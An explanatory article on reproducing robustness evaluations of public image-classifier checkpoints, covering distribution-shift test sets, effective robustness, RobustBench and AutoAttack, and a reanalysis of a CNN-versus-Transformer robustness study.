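# Reproducing robustness evaluations that use public pretrained checkpoints

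## What is a robustness evaluation on an unmodified public checkpoint, and what would count as reproducing it?

A robustness evaluation measures how accurate a trained model remains on inputs that differ from its training data. For an image classifier, which assigns each picture one label from a fixed list, the difference may be slight, as with new photographs of the same kinds of object, or severe, as with drawings, heavy noise, or pixel changes an attacker has chosen to cause an error. Researchers call a systematic difference between test data and training data a distribution shift. The result is usually a single percentage, the share of images the model labels correctly, which readers compare with those of other models.

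In many robustness evaluations, researchers download a checkpoint, the file of trained weights from one training run, and test it without further training. Such a checkpoint is called unmodified, or off-the-shelf. It usually comes from a model library, which is software that supplies model code, downloadable checkpoints and, in most cases, the settings for preparing the input. Common sources are timm and torchvision for image models, RobustBench for models built to withstand attacks, and the Hugging Face Hub, a site that hosts nearly every kind of model. Anyone can download the same file and repeat the test, but this doesn't show whether a second training run would have produced an equally robust model. How much that matters depends on what the study claimed.

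### From library entry to score

Suppose a researcher wants to test the model described in timm's *Model card for vit_base_patch16_224.augreg2_in21k_ft_in1k*. The part of the name before the dot identifies the network's architecture, a base-sized Vision Transformer, which cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and processes them as a sequence. The part after the dot identifies the training, including the two datasets used. The network has 86.6 million parameters, and the checkpoint holds their values.

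One line of code builds the network and loads the downloaded weights. A second switches it to evaluation mode, which turns off operations meant only for training. The researcher then preprocesses each image by resizing, cropping and normalizing it, using the model's own settings, which the code on the card retrieves from the library. The network returns a score for each of 1,000 classes, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Accuracy is the percentage of predictions that are correct. ImageNet, the standard benchmark for this task, has a validation set of 50,000 images, so 40,000 correct predictions make an accuracy of 80%, and one percentage point (a "point" from here on) is 500 images. To measure robustness, the researcher calculates accuracy on a different set of images, taking care to match the labels where the new set covers fewer classes.

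This procedure involves no training because the checkpoint has already been trained. A recipe is everything that defines a training procedure except the seed: the data, the augmentation (random alterations of the training images), the optimizer, the schedule, the resolution and the rule for when to stop. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the training images. Two runs of the same recipe with different seeds produce different checkpoints.

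The Vision Transformer above was trained in two stages by different people. It was first trained on ImageNet-21k for the original papers. Ross Wightman, the creator of timm, then fine-tuned it on ImageNet-1k with additional augmentation and regularization. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a new or narrower dataset. Hugging Face's *Vision Transformer (base-sized model)*, the card of a closely related checkpoint from Google, puts ImageNet-21k at 14 million images in 21,843 classes and the fine-tuning set at 1 million images in 1,000 classes. "Unmodified" therefore means only that the evaluator changed nothing in the checkpoint, whose weights may come from more than one training run or dataset.

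In some model families, each model's name includes this history. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) uses the Big Transfer family, in which BiT-M-R152x4-1k is a ResNet-152x4 pretrained on ImageNet-21k (the "M") and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. Such a name identifies the datasets but not the rest of the recipe. The card for timm's Vision Transformer has more detail, including links to the papers and the original code, but it omits the seed and the fine-tuning settings, such as the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. Since Wightman redid the fine-tuning, a reader cannot assume that the papers' settings apply.

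### What the scores measure

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, divide the tests into natural shifts, which use unmodified images, and synthetic shifts, for which someone alters existing images on purpose. Five test sets recur in this literature:

- ImageNet-V2 is a fresh collection of photographs that repeats the procedure behind the original ImageNet test set. Humans do about equally well on both sets, so the drop that classifiers suffer is hard to blame on worse images or labels.
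- ImageNet-R contains renditions, such as paintings and cartoons, of objects from 200 ImageNet classes.
- ImageNet-A contains web images from 200 classes that a ResNet-50, a widely used older network, misclassified. Models weaker than a ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet score close to chance on it, while scores rise steeply among stronger ones.
- ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings for all 1,000 classes.
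- ImageNet-C applies computed corruptions to ordinary test images, among them noise, blur, simulated fog and snow, and JPEG compression, at several levels of severity.

A score on one of these sets means little without an ordinary ("clean") accuracy on the same classes. *Validation and Benchmark Results*, the notes to timm's published score files, compares ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch scores with accuracy on the full validation set, and ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R scores with accuracy on validation images from the 200 classes each set covers. Subtracting an ImageNet-R score from a 1,000-class accuracy would mix the effect of the shift with the effect of a different label set.

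Attacks need a different measure, because the inputs no longer form a fixed set. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, define robust accuracy as the fraction of test points that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation in an allowed set. For $n$ images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, and a classifier $f$ that gives class $c$ the score $f(x)_c$, this is

$$
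\mathrm{RA}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\arg\max_{c} f(x_i+\delta)_c = y_i \ \text{ for all } \delta\in\Delta\right],
\qquad \Delta=\{\delta : \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon\}.
$$

The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it fails. The set $\Delta$ contains all changes up to size $\varepsilon$. Croce and colleagues use the norm $p=\infty$ and $\varepsilon=4/255$ for ImageNet, which means each colour value in a pixel can change by at most 4 on the scale from 0 to 255.

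The words "for all" make the quantity intractable to compute exactly, so evaluators run an attack, which searches for a perturbation that changes the predicted label. If a model labels 700 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack breaks 300 of those, robust accuracy is at most 40%. A better attack might break 20 more, which would lower the figure to 38% for the same checkpoint. A published robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound specific to a checkpoint, a perturbation budget and an attack. ImageNet-C scores can be computed exactly because they are averages over corruption types and severities, with no search for the worst case. Researchers commonly use "robust accuracy" more broadly to cover both kinds of measurement, meaning the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated perturbation or attack.

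All of these scores tend to rise when a model simply becomes better at the ordinary task, and this complicates any comparison. Taori and colleagues illustrate it with two models. Model A falls from 0.80 on the standard test to 0.75 on the shifted one, and model B falls from 0.90 to 0.76. B has the higher shifted accuracy, but it loses 14 points where A loses 5. To separate robustness from general accuracy they define effective robustness,

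$$
\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big),
$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is standard accuracy, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is shifted accuracy, and $\beta(x)$ is the shifted accuracy that one would expect of an ordinary model whose standard accuracy is $x$. They obtain $\beta$ by plotting many models that have no special robustness training and fitting a line. The line fits best after a logit transformation, $\operatorname{logit}(\alpha)=\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$, which replaces each accuracy by the logarithm of its odds.

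Suppose the fitted line halves the odds of a correct prediction. Model A's standard accuracy of 0.80 is odds of 4 to 1, which become 2 to 1, so $\beta(0.80)=0.667$ and A's effective robustness is $0.75-0.667$, or about +8.3 points. Model B's standard accuracy of 0.90 is odds of 9 to 1, which become 4.5 to 1, so $\beta(0.90)=0.818$ and B's effective robustness is $0.76-0.818$, or about −5.8 points. A therefore leads by about 14 points on effective robustness, even though B leads by one point on raw shifted accuracy.

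Real values are much smaller. Among accurate models tested on newly collected datasets, the leading outliers that Taori and colleagues report had effective robustness of 2.1, 1.5 and 1.1 points. All three were trained on far more data than ImageNet-1k contains, though another model trained on extra data had −0.23. Arguments about which model is more robust are often over a difference of a point or two, which is small enough for the details of a repeat evaluation to matter.

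Effective robustness also depends on the other models in the comparison, because $\beta$ is fitted to them. Two groups could measure exactly the same two accuracies for a checkpoint and still publish different values of $\rho$ if they fitted $\beta$ to different sets of models.

A high $\rho$ does not always mean a better model either, because a training method can raise $\rho$ while lowering both accuracies. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, which is the shifted accuracy of a model with a robustness intervention minus that of the same model without it. On a test with nearly identical video frames, models trained to resist attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. Relative robustness on the same test averaged −8.5 points for ResNet-50 models, so the intervention made them less accurate on the shifted data, on average. A study confined to library checkpoints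 can compute relative robustness only if the library includes the same model with and without the intervention.

The result also depends on when training stopped. Andreassen and colleagues measured effective robustness after each epoch of fine-tuning pretrained models. It rose, peaked and then fell, even as accuracy on both the standard and shifted test sets kept improving. By the end of fine-tuning on ImageNet, a large model had no effective robustness left on ImageNet-V2, though it kept some on ImageNet-R. Libraries normally offer the final checkpoint, so an evaluator who downloads it measures robustness only at that point in training.

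### Three senses of reproducing a result

Researchers use "reproduce" and "replicate" inconsistently. In the usage that goes back to the geophysicist Jon Claerbout, someone who runs the same software on the same data "reproduces" a result. Under the Association for Computing Machinery's 2016 definitions, an independent team that did this with the original materials "replicated" the result, and "reproduction" required materials developed from scratch. *What does research reproducibility mean?* (Goodman, Fanelli and Ioannidis, 2016) proposed adding an adjective to specify what is to be repeated, and *Reproducibility vs. Replicability* (Plesser, 2018) gives the resulting definitions. Methods reproducibility means providing enough detail about procedures and data for others to repeat the procedures exactly. Results reproducibility means getting the same results from an independent study that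 follows the original procedures as closely as possible. Inferential reproducibility means drawing the same conclusions from either an independent replication or a reanalysis of the original study.

For robustness work on checkpoints, methods reproducibility means testing the same file again with the same images, preprocessing and code, and getting the same number. The maintainers of timm did a check of this kind in October 2025, verifying its ImageNet and shifted-test results across several versions of timm and of PyTorch, the library it runs on, according to the release notes in PyPI's *PyTorch Image Models*. Methods reproducibility is the least demanding of the three senses, but AI research often fails to achieve even this. Snelleman, Hoos and Gundersen (2026), in *The cost of reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, reviewed 918 papers from seven leading venues and estimated that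 70.5% had published their implementation. Of the links to such code, 6.7% were dead or empty.

Results reproducibility roughly corresponds to training a new checkpoint with the same recipe and a new seed, then running the same test. The match is only rough because a study of off-the-shelf checkpoints did no training, so one could argue that repeating it independently only requires someone else to write new evaluation code and run it on the old files. That is fair as a description of the measurement, and it is useful because it can expose an error in the original code. But the new code would still measure the same single outcome of training. To learn what the training produces, an independent repetition has to include the training.

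Inferential reproducibility means reaching the same conclusion as the original study, even if the numbers differ. If a study concludes that pretraining on more data improves robustness, another group might test other architectures on other shifted datasets and reach the same conclusion without matching any of the original scores. A study can be reproducible in one sense but not in another. Retraining the models can change every accuracy by a point without changing their ranking. A study's conclusion can also be wrong even if another group reproduces every accuracy exactly.

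Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent (2019), in *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible*, demonstrated that last possibility. They trained ten image-classification architectures on six datasets, ten times each with different seeds. They drew one run per architecture at random, ranked the architectures by test accuracy, and repeated the draw 1,000 times. This imitates a field in which each study trains every model once. On MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits, the ranking changed so much between draws that a conclusion from one would probably not have held in the next. The ranking was steadier on CIFAR-100, a harder set of small photographs, but it took repeated runs to find that out. A researcher who had fixed one seed and published the code would have had a perfectly repeatable ranking of the MNIST models that was quite possibly wrong. The experiment measured ordinary accuracy, so it gives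 no estimate of how much robustness varies between seeds, but the same reasoning applies. Fixing the seed makes a number repeatable by hiding a source of variation, and using a downloaded checkpoint hides it more thoroughly because the seed was fixed before the study began.

### Claims about a file, a recipe or an architecture

Bouthillier and colleagues distinguish a model, meaning an architecture and its usual way of setting initial weights, from an instance, meaning one particular set of trained values. In their view, scientists are mostly interested in models, and "conclusions on a model that are limited to a single instance are very weak." They concede that in practice people may care more about the instance, because that is what they will use. Work with public checkpoints also needs to distinguish between training recipes, since a library may hold several checkpoints of one architecture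 that were trained differently.

A claim about a file concerns one set of weights, for example that this checkpoint, with this preprocessing, correctly labels a certain number of ImageNet-R images. Testing the file again is enough to confirm the claim, provided that everyone has the same file. A name alone may not guarantee that, because the contents of an online repository can change. LibreYOLO's *LibreViTb cls*, a card for a converted copy of the Vision Transformer described above, identifies its source exactly, by library version, code commit and repository revision, and states that the learned parameters are unchanged. For someone about to put that classifier into a product, the claim about the file is the relevant one, and the training seed matters little.

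A claim about a recipe is about what a training procedure tends to produce, for example that extra augmentation during fine-tuning makes a Vision Transformer more robust to corruptions. One checkpoint is only one possible result of that procedure, so supporting the claim requires several training runs. A claim about an architecture is broader. Saying that Vision Transformers are more robust than ResNets means that the difference comes from the network's design, not from the data, augmentation or stopping point used to train the tested checkpoints.

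A label in a results table can make a claim about one checkpoint look like a claim about a whole class of models. Google's checkpoint on Hugging Face and Wightman's in timm have the same architecture, resolution and two training datasets, but they come from different fine-tuning runs. The label "ViT-B/16, ImageNet-21k" fits at least these two files, so if a researcher uses it for a result from one of them, a reader will probably take the number as a fact about Vision Transformers.

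## Why do checkpoints from a shared library make robustness results easier to repeat?

When two groups publish different robustness figures for the same architecture, the gap may come from the networks they tested or from the way they tested them. Let $S_i$ be the score that group $i$ publishes, $\theta_i$ the weights it tested, $R(\theta_i)$ the score those weights would get in a flawless evaluation, and $e_i$ the error from the group's own evaluation, for example because its attack is weak or its cropping is wrong. Then

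$$
S_1-S_2=\big[R(\theta_1)-R(\theta_2)\big]+(e_1-e_2).
$$

If two groups each train their own network and get different robustness results, the difference could come from the networks or the evaluations, and separating the two would take more training runs. If both groups download the same checkpoint, the whole difference comes from the evaluations. The groups can then compare predictions image by image until they find where their procedures diverge.

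The gain is larger for attacks. Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true value, so if a new attack gives a lower figure on the same weights and images, the older figure was too high. Anyone can confirm this without statistics by running the checkpoint on the altered images and checking that it mislabels them. If the network had been retrained, a lower figure might only mean that the second training run produced a weaker model.

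Sharing the weights also lets researchers combine their attacks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends scoring each image by its worst result over all attacks. In the earlier example, a model labels 700 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack breaks 300 of them, so robust accuracy is 40%. If another group's attack breaks only 250 images, but 50 of those survived the first attack, the two attacks together break 350 and robust accuracy falls to 35%. This calculation makes sense only if both groups attacked the same network.

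### The cost of a repeat

A training run that makes 100 passes over ImageNet's roughly one million training images processes about 100 million images and also has to compute weight updates. Testing the finished checkpoint on ImageNet-R takes one pass over 30,000 images. Attacks take more computation than that because they process each image many times. Croce and colleagues timed their standard attack evaluation on a single Tesla V100 graphics processor, and it took between 1.6 and 15.1 hours for the four models they report, so one person could still run it on one rented machine.

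Shared checkpoints also save labour, which may matter more. Carlini and colleagues report that Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long re-implementing defences published at ICLR 2018 as attacking them. At that ratio, working copies of the defences would have cut the total work to about a sixth. Re-implementation meant replacing missing code as well as missing weights, so checkpoints alone would not have saved all of that time.

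Outsiders cannot repeat the training of some models because they don't have the data. The timm collection includes networks that Facebook and Google pretrained on proprietary data, and timm's maintainer notes on PyPI that he has no access to those datasets. Anyone can still test these networks, but outsiders have only the checkpoints to examine.

### Releasing the very model behind the numbers

Carlini and colleagues wrote their advice for people who propose defences, which are changes to a model or its training meant to make it withstand attacks. Other researchers had quickly shown that most proposed defences rested on incorrect or incomplete evaluations. These mistakes are hard for authors to notice because an attack that fails through a correctable setup error looks just like one that fails because the model is robust. Since even careful evaluations can contain such flaws, the paper recommends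 releasing the full source code and the trained model as one of the most useful ways to reach a correct result eventually. The code settles details that don't fit into an eight-page conference paper, and the weights let people with little computing power help check the evaluation.

The released model should be the one that produced the paper's numbers, as far as the numerical software permits. Suppose a paper reports 50% robust accuracy, its authors then release a freshly trained copy, and an outsider's attack lowers that copy's accuracy to 42%. The authors can reply that the copy happens to be weaker than the original, and nobody can prove them wrong without the original weights. If the attack had been run on those weights, its result would correct the paper's figure.

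A public checkpoint also lets outsiders repeat a paper's attacks with the same access to the model. Evaluations of defences usually assume a "white-box" attacker, who knows everything about the model, including its parameters. The strongest attacks use this knowledge to calculate which pixel changes will most increase the model's error. Someone without the weights can query the model, if its owners allow it, or attack a substitute and hope that the altered images also fool the original, but neither method repeats the test that the paper reports.

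Carlini and colleagues also ask authors to include a simple script that runs the complete defence on a given input. Authors tend to write their evaluation code to run fast, which makes it a poor starting point for someone checking whether the defence works at all.

### RobustBench

Croce and colleagues built RobustBench on the same principle, with a public leaderboard and a library of downloadable checkpoints called the Model Zoo. For attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes with 10,000 test images, the leaderboard allows changes of up to 8/255 per colour value, twice the limit for ImageNet. Its ImageNet tests use a fixed random sample of 5,000 validation images because attacking all 50,000 would take too long. The organizers publish the list of sampled images so that others can use them.

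A classifier has to meet three conditions to enter:

- Its output must in general respond to small changes in the input, so that its gradients are not zero. Gradients give the direction in which to change each pixel, and without them the strongest attacks have nothing to follow.
- It must give the same output every time for the same input. Randomness in the model makes the gradients noisy and leaves robust accuracy itself without a clear definition.
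- It must not solve an optimization problem each time it classifies an image, because that makes the gradients very expensive or difficult to compute.

Croce and colleagues argue that defences outside these limits often make standard attacks fail without making the model much more robust. They concede that the limits could discourage research on the excluded defences, and promise to relax the limits once someone finds a reliable standard test.

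Submitters must also have a public paper and share the checkpoint with the organizers, who run the evaluation themselves. An entry without a checkpoint can appear temporarily if its authors have run the standard attacks, but the leaderboard marks it as unverified and the organizers may remove it. Submitters may share the checkpoint privately, but then only the organizers can check the number.

The standard test is AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in a fixed order. The first two are versions of projected gradient descent. In its basic form, this method starts from an image $x$ with label $y$ and repeats the step

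$$
x^{(t+1)}=\Pi\!\left(x^{(t)}+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L\big(f(x^{(t)}),y\big)\right).
$$

The loss $L$ is large when the classifier does badly on the image, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves the result back to the nearest permitted image if the step went too far. A badly chosen $\eta$ can make the attack fail and the model look robust, so AutoAttack adjusts it automatically. The sequence is as follows:

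1. Projected gradient descent with cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers.
2. The same method with a loss called the difference of logits ratio, $-\,(z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i)\,/\,(z_{(1)}-z_{(3)})$, where $z_y$ is the score of the correct class and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. If a network's top scores are 5, 3 and 1 and the highest belongs to the correct class, the loss is −0.5. It is still −0.5 if the network multiplies every score by 100, which changes no prediction but can flatten the gradient of cross-entropy.
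3. The targeted version of an attack called FAB, which looks for the smallest change that turns the prediction into a chosen wrong class.
4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that hurt the classifier.

Each attack works only on the images that survived the attacks before it. In an example from the software's tutorial, by Croce and colleagues, a public checkpoint labels 46 of 50 CIFAR-10 images correctly. Ordinary projected gradient descent leaves 29 correct, a robust accuracy of 58%. The cross-entropy attack from AutoAttack leaves 27, and the attack with the ratio loss causes one more error, which lowers robust accuracy to 52%. The weights and images are the same throughout, so the six-point difference reflects only the strength of the attacks.

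AutoAttack can itself be too weak, so the organizers added a warning for one sign of this. Square Attack has less information than the gradient attacks, so it should rarely succeed where they failed. If it lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after they have finished, the software warns that the result may be unreliable. A model that Xiao and colleagues presented at ICLR 2020 prompted this rule. They reported 52.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but AutoAttack reduced it to 18.50%, with Square Attack alone accounting for more than ten points of the drop. When Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, robust accuracy fell to 7.40%.

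The 2021 paper's breakdown by dataset and type of perturbation adds up to 127 leaderboard entries and 89 entries in the Model Zoo, the library's collection of downloadable models, so the library did not offer weights for 38 of the leaderboard entries. The Model Zoo has since more than doubled. As of May 2026, the tables that Croce and colleagues distribute with the software list 206 entries, with 114 for CIFAR-10, 50 for CIFAR-100 and 42 for ImageNet. The totals include a model once for each table it appears in, and they also include ordinary networks as baselines. The highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from 66.56% in the 2021 paper to 73.71%.

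The library's growth seems to have slowed, as its newest entries date from 2024. The website's leaderboard is slightly larger than the Model Zoo, partly because some authors do not want their models in the Zoo. The instructions recommend the current code because automatic downloads may fail in the packaged stable version. An exact repeat is possible only while someone keeps the files available and the download code working. If both conditions hold, a single command re-runs the evaluation of a listed model.

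### How claimed figures fell

According to Croce and colleagues, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracies than the attacks in the original papers for almost all the models. Some of the corrections are modest. For example, a model from *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (ICML 2020) has a reported robust accuracy of 58% in the RobustBench records and 53.42% under AutoAttack. Other corrections are much larger. Late in 2020, the leaderboard of Croce and colleagues listed four CIFAR-10 defences with robust accuracies between 0%, the score of a network with no defence, and 1.35%, though all four labelled about nine in ten unaltered images correctly. Two of them had passed peer review at major conferences, ICCV 2019 and ICLR 2020.

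Croce and colleagues found only small overestimates on the other leaderboards they examined in this way, for CIFAR-100 and for a different measure of perturbation size on CIFAR-10. Occasionally the original evaluation found a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack did. For one leading entry, a team at DeepMind had measured 65.87%, while AutoAttack gave 65.88%, a difference of one image in 10,000. In such cases, the leaderboard shows the lower figure in a separate column for the best known robust accuracy.

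These corrections are convincing because the organizers test the submitted files. If they had retrained every defence from its published description, critics could have blamed each low score on mistakes in the retraining. The remaining uncertainty is small by comparison, since repeating AutoAttack with other random seeds changed the results by only hundredths of a point.

Checkpoints also make it easy to correct the benchmark. Until May 2022, RobustBench resized and cropped ImageNet-C images that were already the right size. When the maintainers removed this step, the top two models on that leaderboard changed places. Correcting the scores required rerunning the stored models but no new training.

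### New tests for old models

A checkpoint also lets researchers ask questions that its creators never considered. The RobustBench tutorial tests four CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images with heavy simulated fog. The ordinary network labels 74.4% correctly, while three networks trained to resist attacks label 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Someone who had read only the robust accuracies of those three would have expected them to beat the ordinary network. Training against attacks does help on average over all the corruptions in the CIFAR-10 version of ImageNet-C.

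In the 2021 paper, Croce and colleagues used the collection to study calibration, which is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Networks that resist attacks were badly underconfident. Their calibration error averaged 21%, compared with 4% for an ordinary network, and reached 70% in one case. The researchers also used the same checkpoints to study the leakage of private training data and accuracy under natural distribution shift, where their conclusions broadly agreed with those of Taori and colleagues. Training dozens of robust networks for each question would have taken far more computing than these studies did.

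For ordinary classifiers, timm's maintainer has already done much of this work. *Results*, a page in Hugging Face's timm documentation, links to files with ImageNet and shifted-test results for all models with pretrained weights, including those trained by other groups. Besides standard validation accuracy, the files cover ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and a relabelled validation set that corrects annotation mistakes. For each shifted set, *Validation and Benchmark Results* describes columns for the change in accuracy and rank relative to clean images, so a reader can see which models drop in rank under the shift. The maintainer checked these files across software versions in October 2025, so a newcomer whose result differs has reason to suspect their own setup first.

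The published accuracies are precise enough to check an evaluation setup against. The documentation lists an accuracy of 79.038% for a ResNet-50 that the maintainer trained himself, tested at 224 pixels with bicubic resizing. On 50,000 images, that is exactly 39,519 correct predictions. A researcher who gets 39,100 with the same checkpoint should look for an error in the preprocessing before testing on sketches or cartoons.

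The clean accuracy scores in the tables may be slightly too high. Developers use the ImageNet validation set to choose among models during training, so it is not a true test set, as stated in the notes. Inflated clean scores would make the drop in accuracy on a shifted set look larger than it is.

### Overfitting to popular files

A field that tests its ideas on the same few checkpoints may learn little about other models. Croce and colleagues raised this problem themselves. Researchers with a new attack commonly tried it on the public models of Madry and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues, because those defences had withstood many thorough evaluations. That left only two models for CIFAR-10 and two for MNIST. An attack has many adjustable parts, such as the loss, step size and number of restarts. A researcher who tries dozens of variants on one network and publishes the best may have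 found settings that suit only that network.

The leading attacks on Madry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model had little room left to improve. The best attack beat the runner-up by 0.03 percentage points, and the runner-up beat the third by 0.04, which are differences of three and four images out of 10,000. Such small margins are almost no evidence of which attack would do best on an unfamiliar defence. The evidence for overfitting is indirect, however, and Croce and colleagues say only that some attacks "may already overfit" to these models.

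If attacks are tuned too closely to the shared checkpoints, claims about the attacks become less reliable. The robust accuracy measured for a checkpoint is still a valid upper bound on its true robust accuracy, because an altered image that fools the network counts as a failure however much tuning it took to find.

Croce and colleagues replied by offering a larger collection, so that a new attack has to work on dozens of models. This should help, but less than the number of entries suggests. In 2021 every network in the Model Zoo was a variation on ResNet or WideResNet, and the most robust entries all used some form of adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images. The current ImageNet tables are more varied and include several kinds of Transformer, but some entries don't come from separate training runs. MeanSparse, which has several entries near the top, modifies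 networks after training, and MixedNUTS combines existing classifiers without training them further. Testing an attack on both a network and its modified copy therefore does not give two independent results.

Defences can also overfit, which is more harmful because it inflates the scores. AutoAttack is public and fixed, so developers can keep adjusting a defence until AutoAttack fails, whether or not the model has become more robust. Carlini and colleagues argued before AutoAttack existed that running standard attacks with default settings is not enough, and that a real test needs an adaptive attack, designed against the particular defence. Croce and colleagues accept the value of adaptive attacks, but point out that they take a lot of time and cannot be standardized. As a compromise, they test everything with AutoAttack and publish any lower figure that outsiders obtain. That seems reasonable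 for ranking many models, if outsiders actually attack them. The automatic warning cannot replace those outside attacks, because a defence that weakened all four of AutoAttack's attacks equally would not trigger it.

Corruption benchmarks have the same problem, and old checkpoints can help address it. In May 2022 the RobustBench maintainers added a test with 12 corruptions that are more realistic and account for a scene's three-dimensional geometry, partly because existing models might have overfitted to ImageNet-C. A checkpoint trained before the new test existed cannot have been tuned to it, so if it does well on ImageNet-C and poorly on the newer corruptions, it has probably overfitted to ImageNet-C. The leaderboard still ranks its entries by ImageNet-C.

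## What can others repeat in a study that mixes library checkpoints with its own fine-tuning?

Some studies test public checkpoints as downloaded and then train their own models for an experiment that no existing checkpoint suits. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) did both in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*. They examined the widely held view that Vision Transformers are more robust than convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the older family that includes ResNets. Many researchers had attributed this supposed advantage to self-attention, which lets distant image patches exchange information directly, whereas a CNN slides small filters across the image. Pinto and colleagues concluded that neither family is clearly more robust.

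The study compared 13 models. Nine are CNNs: six from the Big Transfer (BiT) family and three sizes of ConvNeXt, a newer design that borrows much of its structure and training recipe from Transformers. The other four are Transformers: ViT-B/16, ViT-L/16, and two sizes of Swin, which computes attention within small windows that shift from layer to layer. All but one of the experiments used unmodified checkpoints from timm. For the remaining experiment, a test of "simplicity bias", the researchers fine-tuned the models themselves.

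### Finding the same files

Someone repeating the part that uses unmodified checkpoints knows the library, the model names, the training datasets (ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet-1k) and the test sets. Pinto and colleagues' paper and its appendix don't give the timm version or the exact checkpoint names, and they don't link to any code. Five AI, the company where two of the authors worked, offers the paper for download on its publications page, also without code.

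The study probably used timm 0.6 or earlier. According to PyPI's *(Unofficial) PyTorch Image Models*, timm's stable releases were still numbered 0.6 in February 2023, and updates made after 10 October 2022 were available only in pre-releases or the development code.

The model names leave more room for error. At least three timm checkpoints now fit the name BiT-R50x1. Hugging Face hosts one without ImageNet-1k fine-tuning, which has 21,843 output classes, and another with it. A third, described in Hugging Face's *Model card for resnetv2_50x1_bit.goog_distilled_in1k*, was trained to imitate a teacher model. The training history that Pinto and colleagues give suggests they used the second. For ViT-B/16, the training history does not identify which checkpoint they used, because it fits both the one that timm's creator fine-tuned again and the one in Hugging Face's *vit_base_patch16_224.augreg_in21k_ft_in1k*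 (2022). The Hub's record of the second file begins in December 2022, after the study appeared, but the same weights may have been available elsewhere.

A published accuracy can help identify which checkpoint a study used. ViT-B/16 scored 78.01% on ImageNet, or about 39,005 correct predictions. Someone repeating the study could narrow the candidate checkpoints using Hugging Face's published results for timm, then run each remaining one with the same preprocessing and look for that count.

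Searching for the ViT-B/16 checkpoint would be worth the trouble because the model's scores look oddly low. With timm's preprocessing, it correctly labels 77.85% of ImageNet and 18.33% of ImageNet-Sketch, while a Swin-B trained without ImageNet-21k reaches 83.08% and 32.62%. Without the checkpoint's name, nobody can tell whether the ViT-B/16 training recipe was worse or the authors loaded a different file from the one they describe, though either may be the cause.

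### Two preprocessing pipelines

For the main tables, the authors resize every image to 256 by 256 pixels, keep the central 224 by 224 (about 77% of the area), and normalize with the training set's mean and standard deviation. Taken literally, this description means squeezing a rectangular photograph into a square, whereas the usual procedure resizes the shorter side to 256 and keeps the proportions. The authors also don't name the interpolation method used for resizing.

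*An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* repeats the tests in its appendix with timm's recommended settings for each model. The table gives accuracy in percent, first with the common pipeline and then with timm's settings.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-R50x1 | 74.03 → 80.05 | 10.97 → 26.89 | 39.87 → 38.98 | 27.34 → 24.72 |
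| BiT-R50x3 | 77.92 → 83.59 | 24.08 → 46.72 | 46.39 → 47.25 | 33.47 → 32.81 |
| BiT-R101x1 | 75.85 → 82.04 | 16.29 → 38.32 | 41.72 → 43.65 | 28.69 → 29.10 |
| BiT-R101x3 | 78.20 → 84.19 | 27.11 → 53.12 | 47.00 → 50.14 | 34.15 → 36.29 |
| BiT-R152x2 | 78.00 → 84.17 | 27.15 → 52.97 | 48.02 → 51.02 | 35.70 → 36.96 |
| BiT-R152x4 | 78.16 → 84.49 | 30.84 → 58.52 | 47.57 → 54.06 | 35.08 → 41.17 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 85.53 → 85.53 | 52.63 → 52.63 | 62.46 → 62.46 | 48.64 → 48.62 |
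| ConvNeXt-L | 86.29 → 86.29 | 58.23 → 58.23 | 64.57 → 64.57 | 50.08 → 50.06 |
| ConvNeXt-XL | 86.58 → 86.58 | 61.11 → 61.11 | 66.01 → 66.01 | 52.67 → 52.67 |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.01 → 77.85 | 24.17 → 23.31 | 43.15 → 43.09 | 18.18 → 18.33 |
| ViT-L/16 | 84.38 → 84.33 | 47.08 → 46.36 | 61.54 → 61.75 | 45.96 → 46.21 |
| Swin-B | 84.71 → 84.81 | 49.72 → 49.88 | 59.63 → 59.81 | 45.07 → 45.43 |
| Swin-L | 85.83 → 85.95 | 59.52 → 58.96 | 64.24 → 64.44 | 48.87 → 49.06 |

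Only the BiT models change much. Each gains about six points on ImageNet and between 16 and 28 on ImageNet-A. But the smallest, BiT-R50x1, loses 0.9 points on ImageNet-R and 2.6 on ImageNet-Sketch. Its accuracy gap between ImageNet and ImageNet-Sketch therefore grows from 46.7 points to 55.3, even though the weights are the same.

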